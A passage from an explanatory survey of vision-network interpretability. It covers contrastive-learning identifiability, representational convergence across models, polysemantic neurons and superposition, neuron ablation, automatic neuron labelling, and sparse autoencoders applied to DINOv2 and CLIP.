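A contrastive loss also uses the fact that two crops come from the same photograph. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, show that this can be enough to recover the true factors up to a rotation. They make several assumptions:

- Each picture comes from a list of hidden factors, and different lists give different pictures.
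- The lists correspond to points on a sphere, and all points are equally likely.
- The factors of two matching pictures are close together, with probabilities that follow a specific bell-like curve on the sphere.
- The network is flexible enough, reaches the lowest loss, and compares each picture with an unlimited number of others.

Under these conditions, the loss is lowest when the similarities between representations match those between the hidden factors. A mapping that preserves all these similarities can only rotate or reflect the sphere, so the network recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

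Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten artificial factors scrambled by a network with random weights. A linear regression from the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors, and at least 98% in variants that violated the assumptions about the distributions. The method failed when the factors varied less across the whole dataset than within matching pairs, because matching and non-matching pictures then looked alike.

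They also removed the rotation by using a loss that measures distance as the sum of absolute differences. With this loss, a change of 1 in a single factor counts as 1, but after a 45-degree rotation the same change counts as 1.41. When the factors of matching pictures vary in a way that fits this distance, the network recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale. In the tests that met the assumptions, the average correlation with the true factors was at least 98.6%. It fell to between 44% and 60% when the network's outputs had no fixed limits and either the loss or the true variation within pairs was the same in every direction. No one can run this test on ordinary photographs, because their true factors are unknown.

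Wang and colleagues remove the rotation by adding a ReLU to the network's output, so no number can be negative. In the example with cats at (1, 0) and cars at (0, 1), a turn in either direction makes one of the numbers negative unless it only swaps the two axes. They prove that the solution is then unique except for the order and scale of the neurons, if every hidden class has at least one picture that belongs only to that class and if matching pictures are independent draws from the same class.

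The independence assumption is strong. Two crops of the same photograph show the same animal, lighting and background, so they are much more alike than two random pictures of cats. Wang and colleagues reply that the hidden classes can be finer than human ones, and at the extreme every photograph can be its own class. This preserves the theorem but makes it less relevant to interpretation, because a neuron that matches a hidden class might detect one type of car, or even a single photograph, instead of anything people would look for.

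With this change, about 90% of the numbers in each picture's representation became zero, and the pictures that activated a given neuron most were more often of the same kind. Wang and colleagues also measured how much information each neuron holds that the others lack. This score rose from 0.79 to 5.93 for the top ten neurons, but barely changed across all neurons, from 0.47 to 0.48. The change didn't reduce accuracy, which rose slightly on most tests.

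Two papers from 2026 extend both kinds of result. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* proves that methods based on prediction can recover the hidden factors up to an affine transformation, which allows stretching and shifting as well as rotation. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, the middle layers of many kinds of network are nearly the same from one training run to another, except for a rigid transformation such as a rotation. Linear ICA can then find a common set of axes, up to their order and signs. However, ICA relies on the factors not being Gaussian, so it could not find these axes if a method like LeJEPA achieved its goal perfectly.

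*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) uses augmentations to supply the missing information. The program records how strongly it applies each augmentation to a picture. Different factors vary by different amounts as these strengths change, and the pattern identifies the factors except for their order, scale and starting point. In experiments with simple shapes, the learned axes matched the true factors better, even though the training did not specify which augmentation went with which axis. But a person has to think of a factor before targeting it with an augmentation, so the approach is less useful for discovering unexpected features.

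### Whether different networks learn the same thing

If all good networks learned the same representation, researchers would have to interpret it only once. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. One reason it gives is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general networks have less room to differ.

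Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by finding each picture's nearest neighbours in both representations and counting how many were the same. If three of the ten nearest pictures match, the score is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Better language models, given captions of the pictures, also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

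*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the trend came from how researchers measure similarity. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity appeared by chance. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models, measured with the common metric linear CKA, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models were therefore more similar to vision models in which items they place close together, but much less consistently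 in how far apart they place them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

The agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between DINOv2 and a language model with larger collections. The score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and captions to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car in both models. In a large one, the vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the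 two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Agreement between models of the same kind was much more stable, so the hypothesis has better support among vision models than across images and text.

High similarity between models doesn't necessarily come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, which fell to 0.612 after training. The models were similar before training because they shared an architecture.

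Even perfect agreement on these measures would not show what any neuron responds to. Huh and colleagues define a representation by the similarities it produces between inputs, and rotation leaves those unchanged. A network with cats at (1, 0) and cars at (0, 1) would agree completely with one that has cats at (0.71, 0.71) and cars at (−0.71, 0.71), although only the first has a neuron that responds only to cats. Matching individual neurons across networks is stronger evidence, and Huh and colleagues cite research on "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

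But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar internal structure in many networks isn't enough to establish what a representation is about. Suppose nearly all the cats in the training pictures are indoors. Several networks could then develop the same neuron, and it might respond to cats, to small furry animals or to fur in indoor light. The agreement between the networks wouldn't show which description is right. To find out, someone has to think of the alternatives and test the neuron on pictures that distinguish them, such as a cat in the snow or a rabbit on a sofa.

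## Why a single neuron rarely has a single meaning

If a loss depends only on similarities between representations, rotating all the representations together leaves it unchanged. Such a loss is therefore no reason to expect one neuron for each concept, even though the search for the cat neuron suggested that trained networks have them. Other parts of a network can favour particular axes, so only experiments can show whether single neurons have single meanings.

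### Random combinations of neurons

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions. For each neuron, they picked out the pictures that activated it most from a set the network had not trained on. For each random direction, they multiplied every neuron's activation by a random weight, added the results, and picked out the pictures with the highest totals.

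Szegedy and colleagues first compared single neurons with random combinations of neurons in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pictures that most strongly activated one neuron shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those that most strongly activated one random combination shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results with AlexNet on photographs. They concluded that there is no distinction between single high-level neurons and random combinations of them, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

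They judged the pictures by eye and gave no score, so the evidence for such a broad conclusion is weak. The highest-scoring pictures can also make a direction that responds to two objects look as if it responds to only one. Suppose a direction gives a weight of 0.8 to a cat neuron and 0.6 to a car neuron, and each neuron outputs 1 for its own object and 0 otherwise. If no picture shows both objects, pictures of cats score 0.8 and pictures of cars score 0.6, so the top ten can all be cats. The direction then looks like a cat detector, although it responds three quarters as strongly to cars.

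Szegedy and colleagues also used the 2012 YouTube network, which they called QuocNet after Quoc Le, but not for this comparison. They trained a car classifier on QuocNet's last layer, then found tiny changes to the pixels that made the classifier miss cars it had recognised before. This was part of their other well-known finding, that barely visible changes to pictures can make networks misclassify them. Le and colleagues had compared the cat neuron with random weights and simple filters, but not with random combinations of the trained neurons. So neither paper shows whether the cat neuron was better than a random direction in the same layer.

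### Scoring neurons against labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. It combined several datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. For most of these concepts, people had marked which pixels show the concept.

A neuron in a convolutional network outputs a number for each position in a picture. For every neuron, the program sets a threshold that only 0.5% of these numbers exceed across the whole dataset. The positions above the threshold form the neuron's active region, which the program enlarges to the size of the picture and compares with the marked region for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

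IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

with both areas summed over the dataset. If the active region covers 100 pixels, the cats cover 150 and the two share 50, the score is 50 / (100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If the two regions are the same size, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each region overlaps the other. The best detectors for buses and airplanes scored above 0.25, which corresponds to an overlap of more than 40%. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors, but not the ranking of the networks.

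People did not always agree with the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters could make sense of 194 of the 256 neurons. They accepted the program's label for 71% of these, and a label written by a person for 91%. For one neuron in the layer below, people wrote "windows", while the program's label was "chequered".

Bau and colleagues tested whether concepts align with individual neurons more than with random directions by randomly rotating the 256 activations of that last layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a significant drop in both. After they retrained the layers above the rotated activations,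 the network classified 51.7% of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

Both groups' results are consistent with the whole representation holding the information, since a rotation preserves it. They conflict on whether single neurons are special. Network Dissection has the better evidence because it scores a neuron over the whole dataset instead of only its top pictures. Zhou and colleagues found a random combination of neurons whose top pictures looked like a consistent set of heads, but it scored lower than the best single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues were probably right that random directions look meaningful in their top pictures, but wrong to infer that neurons are no better. Still, the rotated axes matched a fifth as many concepts as the original ones, and other rotated axes may have encoded something consistent outside Broden's 1,197 concepts.

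### Networks trained without labels

Most of these networks were trained on labelled images, but Bau and colleagues also examined ten self-supervised versions of AlexNet, trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, colouring grey images and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Of all the AlexNet versions, the one trained with scene labels had detectors for the most concepts. The self-supervised versions had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors.

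The task also affected which detectors formed. The network that coloured grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. The sound network had some detectors for objects and parts, and the puzzle network had some for people's heads.

A neuron can match a named object even if the network was trained without labels for that object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), for example, describes neurons that match trees in networks trained to classify or generate scenes. But the comparison suggests that the cat neuron was not typical of unsupervised learning, at least in the years that followed. It is weaker evidence about current networks, because all these tasks are older than SimCLR and DINO. The test may also favour networks trained with labels, since it counts only concepts that people had already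 chosen to annotate.

### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Network Dissection gives each neuron only its highest-scoring label, even if several labels score above the threshold. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) points out that this hides neurons that match several distinct concepts.

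*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images computed by feature visualisation show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, which is evidence against the neuron responding to something they share, such as two round shapes side by side.

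In other cases the computed image merges the patterns. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows one neuron's image as a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, and the search produced the same hybrid wherever it started. The pattern in the Google network that looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat may have had a similar origin.

It isn't always clear whether a neuron has two meanings or one broad one. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to both airplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as "aviation". The same paper has a clearer case of two meanings, a neuron that responds strongly to donuts and carrots. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measuring this by grouping the pictures that excite a neuron and calculating how much the groups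 differ in meaning, though someone still has to decide how large a difference counts as separate meanings.

Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them affects 25 pairs of meanings at once. Olah and colleagues note that nobody can separate these pairs by looking at the weight.

### More features than neurons

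A rotation can make neurons polysemantic, but if there are as many neurons as features, turning the representation back separates them again.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a cause that no rotation can undo. Superposition means that a network encodes more features than it has neurons, as directions that overlap. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

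h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of learned constants. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

In one experiment, networks had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were usually active, the networks encoded the two most important ones as directions at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the networks encoded four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they encoded all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

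Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. Suppose the features are, in order around the pentagon, cat, car, tree, chair and bird. The network reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction.

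| Reading for | Only a cat | A cat and a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Tree | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chair | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Bird | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only a cat is present, the errors are easy to remove. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the two small positive ones. This leaves 0.69 for the cat and zero for everything else, and slightly longer directions could bring the cat's value back to 1.

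With a cat and a tree together, the same steps give 0.31 for "car" and zero for "cat" and "tree", so the network would detect a car that isn't there and miss both objects present.

Such mistakes matter less if they are rare. If five features are each active for 10% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together for 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

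The ReLU is also necessary. The losses below are summed over the five features, with one feature fully active at a time, equal importance, and b set to zero.

| Arrangement | Loss without the ReLU | Loss with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three ignored | 3 | 3 |
| Four features in two opposite pairs, one ignored | 5 | 1 |
| Five features in a pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Each ignored feature adds 1 to the loss, and each overlap adds its square. Without the ReLU, ignoring three features gives the lowest loss. Adding the ReLU removes the loss from negative overlaps, so the pentagon then has the lowest loss.

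Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. If the first neuron lines up with "cat", it outputs 1 for a cat, but also 0.31 for a car or a bird. Turning the pentagon changes these numbers, but five features still can't each have their own neuron when there are only two neurons.

Larger networks have room for many more features because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In a representation of 2,048 numbers, like that of a ResNet-50, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically only about 0.02 away from zero. A network could therefore encode many more features than it has neurons with little interference, as long as few are active at once. This is a reasonable assumption for pictures, since most contain only a few of the things a picture could show.

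Elhage and colleagues used artificial features and caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. An earlier experiment by Bau and colleagues fits the theory that features share neurons for lack of space. When they tripled the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768, detectors for many more concepts appeared, although the accuracy hardly changed. But increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 added few further concepts, so either the network had run out of features that help to classify scenes, or something else was limiting it.

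Superposition also makes it harder to compare networks by counting interpretable neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that its effects differ from model to model. A self-supervised network could have few neurons that detect objects because it hasn't learned about objects, or because it encodes them as directions across many neurons. Network Dissection can't distinguish between these possibilities, which is one reason researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for directions.

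### Deleting selective neurons

Even a neuron that responds only to cats may have little effect on the network's performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by fixing neurons' outputs at zero and measuring how much the network's loss rose. They cite the 2012 Google paper as an example of research that highlights selective neurons.

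They defined a neuron's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A neuron that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

Deleting the more selective neurons did little or no extra damage in three image networks, which suggests that these neurons are not especially important. In a network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In one trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed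 no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, deleting highly selective neurons was no more harmful than deleting others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or computing the images that excite them most, may be misleading. They trained all their networks on labels, so the result may not hold for unsupervised ones. They also measured selectivity only for whole classes, and acknowledged it was unclear whether the result extends to features such as ears or wheels. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a contrasting study by Ukita, in which deleting neurons selective for edge orientation, a simpler feature, hurt accuracy more than deleting less selective ones.

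Redundancy is a more basic problem. If two neurons both respond to cats and a later layer needs only one, deleting one does no harm unless the other is deleted too. *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that when researchers deleted many neurons together, the results suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all.

Researchers can also change selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity to the training objective to test whether a network needs selective neurons at all. Networks with less selectivity coped better with naturally degraded pictures. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that more selectivity made networks more resistant to deliberately misleading changes, and that selective neurons were important for learning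 early in training. Selectivity therefore seems to have some function, but a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much a finished network depends on that neuron.

The cat neuron's 74.8% accuracy is therefore no evidence of how important it is. In the network trained without labels, no layer came after the cat neuron, so nothing used its output. Deleting it could have mattered only in the version to which the researchers added ImageNet classifiers, and they don't report trying this. Deleting it would probably have changed little even there, because the overlapping pools encouraged neighbouring neurons to respond to similar patterns.

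### Automatic names for neurons

Researchers can't inspect every neuron by hand, so since about 2022 they have used language models and image models to label neurons automatically. One of the first such systems, MILAN, uses a small language model trained on human-written descriptions to describe the pictures that activate a neuron most.

CLIP-Dissect names neurons using CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to give a picture and a matching text similar representations. The program shows a set of pictures to the network under study and records each neuron's activations. CLIP then scores how well each picture matches each entry in a list of concepts. Each neuron gets the name of the concept whose match scores across the pictures are most similar to the neuron's activations. The method requires a list of concepts and a suitable image-text model, but no hand-marked regions. *Mammo-CLIP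 Dissect* (2025) adapts it to mammograms by replacing CLIP with a model made for them.

MAIA gives a language model tools to investigate a neuron. The model can look at the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images or edit existing ones, and then write a description of the neuron.

Early tests of these methods usually asked people whether a name fitted the pictures that excited a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this test ignores weaker activations and pictures that fit the name but don't excite the neuron. If a neuron responds to all dogs but most strongly to Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" would pass the test and still be a poor description.

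The study covered 100 random neurons in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained with ImageNet's labels. It measured how well each neuron's activations correlated with the presence of the concept in its proposed name across ImageNet's validation pictures. Having people label every picture would have cost about $600 per name, so raters labelled only 90 pictures per name, chosen to be informative, at a cost of $0.72.

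| Method | How it chooses a name | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Finds the listed concept that best predicts the activations over their whole range | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Compares activations with CLIP's matches for listed concepts | 0.16 |
| MAIA | Lets a language model run experiments | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Finds the class label that best separates high activations from low ones | 0.12 |
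| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model summarise captions of the top pictures | 0.12 |

MILAN was excluded from the human study because it scored only 0.09 and 0.02 on the two networks in an automatic version of the test.

These correlations are low. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for cats and for cars and 0 for everything else, and each appears in 1% of the pictures. The name "cat" misses half of what the neuron responds to, but still has a correlation of 0.70 with the neuron's output. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which lowered the scores somewhat, but most of the names still leave out much of what the neurons respond to.

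Several concepts usually describe a neuron better than one. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron with a formula such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the automatic test on the ResNet-50, the version of the method that uses ImageNet's labels scored 0.18 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with an average of 4.4. This is further evidence that most of these neurons don't have a single meaning, although even the longer descriptions are incomplete.

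Newer methods are better at finding what activates a neuron. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest a concept and an image generator to make five pictures of it. It measures how strongly the pictures activate the neuron, and the language model uses the results to suggest another concept. After ten rounds, the language model also tries a more general description. One neuron was initially labeled "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly.

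LINE also named neurons in DINOv3, a model trained without labels. Its names had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect. The AUC is the probability that a picture of the named concept activates the neuron more than a picture from a comparison set, so 0.5 is chance. But the correlation between the neurons' activations and how well each picture matched the name was only about 0.03. Both results can hold if pictures of the named concept reliably activate a neuron but many other pictures do too. LINE is likely to produce such names because it searches for the concept that activates the neuron most strongly.

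The labels can also depend on which pictures the researchers use. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports tests of CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on 100 random resamplings of the pictures. Network Dissection's labels were more stable. CLIP-Dissect tended to choose more abstract labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are hard to picture.

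All these methods can only label neurons with concepts that people can already put into words. CLIP-Dissect can only use concepts that someone has put on its list. LINE is less restricted, and on average 25% of the concepts it found were missing from its initial fixed vocabulary. But its language model still has to generate a phrase for the concept, and its image generator has to be able to draw it. If a neuron responds to a visual pattern that people have no word for, these methods will return the nearest phrase, and the AUC can be high even though the phrase is wrong.

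## Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

If a network encodes more features than it has neurons, labeling its neurons one by one can't separate those features. Researchers therefore look for the directions in activation space that encode them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the first network's activations.

### The linear representation hypothesis

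The method assumes that a network's activations are sums of a few features. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, for the activations a of a single token:

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each z is the amount of that feature in the token. The hypothesis also requires that there are many more directions than neurons, that any two directions are nearly at right angles, and that only a few of the amounts are nonzero. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary.

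*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dictionary can meet all three conditions even if people can't interpret its directions. The conditions are mathematical and don't test whether the directions match human concepts.

### From activations to a code and back

The basic version of an SAE, which Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, has three formulas:

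f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

Here x is the list of activations for one patch, W₁ and W₂ are weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. The encoder turns x into a code f, with one number for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W₂, by that feature's number in f and adds the results. The loss L combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the sum of the numbers in f.

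After every update, the training program resets each direction to length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions, which the 2012 Google formula did not prevent.

The toy network's pentagon, with five features in two neurons, shows what the penalty does. A picture with only a cat gives the activation (1, 0), which is the cat direction. The decoder can rebuild this activation from 1.00 of "cat", or from 1.62 each of "car" and "bird", the directions on either side of it. Neither code has any reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first.

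The sparsest code isn't always the right one. A cat and a tree together give exactly the same activation as a car feature at strength 0.62, and the sparsity penalty favors the car even when the cat and tree are the correct answer. Like the toy network, the method depends on few features being active at once.

The penalty also makes the code slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the loss for the cat picture is lowest when the code is 0.95 instead of 1. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the K largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK keeps an average of K features per patch across a batch. With two patches and K = 2, it could use three features for a complicated patch and one for a plain patch.

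During training, some features stop responding to any input. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) revives these dead features with a second loss that trains them to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left by the active features.

Fel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on activations from DINOv2-B, a version of DINOv2 that represents each token as 768 numbers. Each image is represented by 261 tokens: 256 patches, the class token and four registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. The SAE has 32,000 features, of which an average of eight are active for each token. Its reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variance in the activations (R²), so any explanation based on these features misses up to 12% of it.

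This is unsupervised learning with a sparse autoencoder, as in 2012, but the input is a network's activations instead of video frames. The loss again has no term for cats or any other object, so the features have no labels. Looking at each of the 32,000 features for one minute would take 533 hours.

### What the features of DINOv2 respond to

Fel and colleagues narrowed the search to the features that matter for particular tasks. They trained linear probes on DINOv2's activations and calculated how much each feature contributes to a probe's output, which is simple because the decoder and the probe are both linear. If a feature's average amount is 0.2 and its direction has a dot product of 3 with the probe's weights for "rabbit", the feature adds 0.6 to the average rabbit score.

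Probes for classification used a wide range of features, while those for outlining objects and estimating depth used fewer. The top 50 features for outlining objects all responded along edges and contours. To study depth, the researchers removed shadows, fine texture or perspective lines from pictures and recorded which features changed. The depth features fell into three main groups, based on whether they depended on perspective, shadows or abrupt changes in texture, although some depended on several of these cues. DINOv2 had learned the depth features from flat pictures without any depth measurements.

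Fel and colleagues found features they call "Elsewhere". For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active across most of the picture but not on the animal. When the researchers covered the animal, the feature disappeared, so it seems to encode something like "there is a rabbit here, but not in this patch" rather than just background. This is possible because attention gives each patch's token information about the rest of the picture.

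Naming a feature by the patches where it is active can be misleading, as "elsewhere" features show. Someone looking at a map of those patches could easily conclude that the probe recognises rabbits by the grass around them. Ro and colleagues discuss a related ambiguity, in which a feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to its fur. To measure this, they crop a picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare the feature's activations on the patches both crops share. If the pattern moves although the pixels are the same, the feature depends on the wider picture.

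Hundreds of other features were active only in the registers and responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. Three features were active throughout the dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Almost no direction lined up with a single neuron, which is good evidence that DINOv2 spreads its features over many neurons.

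SAEs can also show how features change from layer to layer. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues examined 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers and found a progression from simple patterns to whole objects and scenes.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Masking an animal tests what a feature responds to. To test what a feature does, researchers have to change the feature itself. Stevens and colleagues do this in six steps:

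1. Encode a patch's activations x as a code f, and reconstruct them as x̂.
2. Record the error, x − x̂.
3. Change one number in the code, for example by setting "sand" to zero.
4. Decode the new code.
5. Add the error back, so that nothing else about the patch changes.
6. Compare the outputs for the original and the edited activations.

Because the decoder is linear, this is the same as adding (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ to x, where fⱼ and f′ⱼ are the old and new amounts of the feature. If "sand" goes from 3 to 0, the activations move three units against the sand direction.

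Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on the second-to-last layers of DINOv2 and CLIP. They also trained two linear classifiers, one for DINOv2 that labels every patch of a scene and one for CLIP that recognises 200 bird species.

| Network | Feature suppressed | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Sand | Sand | Earth and water |
| DINOv2 | Bed | Bed | Pillow and table |
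| DINOv2 | Car | Cars and a van | Neither |
| CLIP | Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| CLIP | Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Grey kingbird |
| CLIP | Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |

The changes make sense because Clark's nutcracker resembles a blue jay but isn't blue, and a grey kingbird looks much like a tropical kingbird without the yellow chest. In the scenes, the researchers suppressed the feature in every patch, and the labels of unrelated objects hardly changed.

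This is better evidence than a probe or a set of top pictures, because it shows that a later step depends on the feature. But the researchers found the features by hand and give no success rate, so the failure rate of such edits is unknown. The output also comes from a classifier trained with labels, so the tests show that the classifier uses the sand feature, but not that the feature was necessary for DINOv2's training.

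Stevens and colleagues also compared the dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. The DINOv2 feature closest to CLIP's Brazil feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its top pictures in ImageNet were of lamps. The researchers conclude that CLIP learned such abstract features because it trained on captions. This is plausible, since the word "Brazil" in captions can connect pictures that look different, but failing to find a feature in one dictionary doesn't prove that the network lacks it.

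### Different runs, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them between runs. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

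Their experiments covered only language models, but *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a similar problem in vision models, where small changes to the dataset can significantly alter the dictionary. Older methods of finding directions were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

*Archetypal SAE* proposes that every direction should be a weighted average of real activations. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction (0.5, 0.5) would be allowed, but (−1, 0) would not. Fel and colleagues applied this method to DINOv2, with 128,000 typical activations as the points to average. The method makes dictionaries more reproducible but not necessarily correct, because a strict enough rule could make every run produce the same arbitrary directions.

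Features can be useful even if another run would divide the activations differently. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features gave competitive results on pictures unlike those in the training data.

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (April 2026), Walker, Humayun and colleagues compared dictionaries for DINOv2 and DINOv3. For each DINOv2 feature, they found the DINOv3 feature with the highest cosine similarity. For a large proportion, that similarity was only about 0.4. They expected DINOv3 to refine DINOv2's features, so they conclude that those without a close match are artefacts.

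That conclusion is too strong, because separately trained networks can encode the same feature along different axes. A low similarity score is informative only if the researchers first rotate one representation to match the other, and Walker and colleagues describe computing the similarities directly. They found few matching directions, but this doesn't establish how many features the networks share.

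The same paper has a better argument against relying on activations alone. Walker and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of clothing with added colours. A probe could read the colour from the activations even when it was random and so useless for the task. They then replaced the activations with what they call centroids, which measure how the sum of a component's outputs changes with each of its inputs. The probe could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that it helped with the task. An SAE trained on activations could likewise find features that the network encodes but doesn't use.

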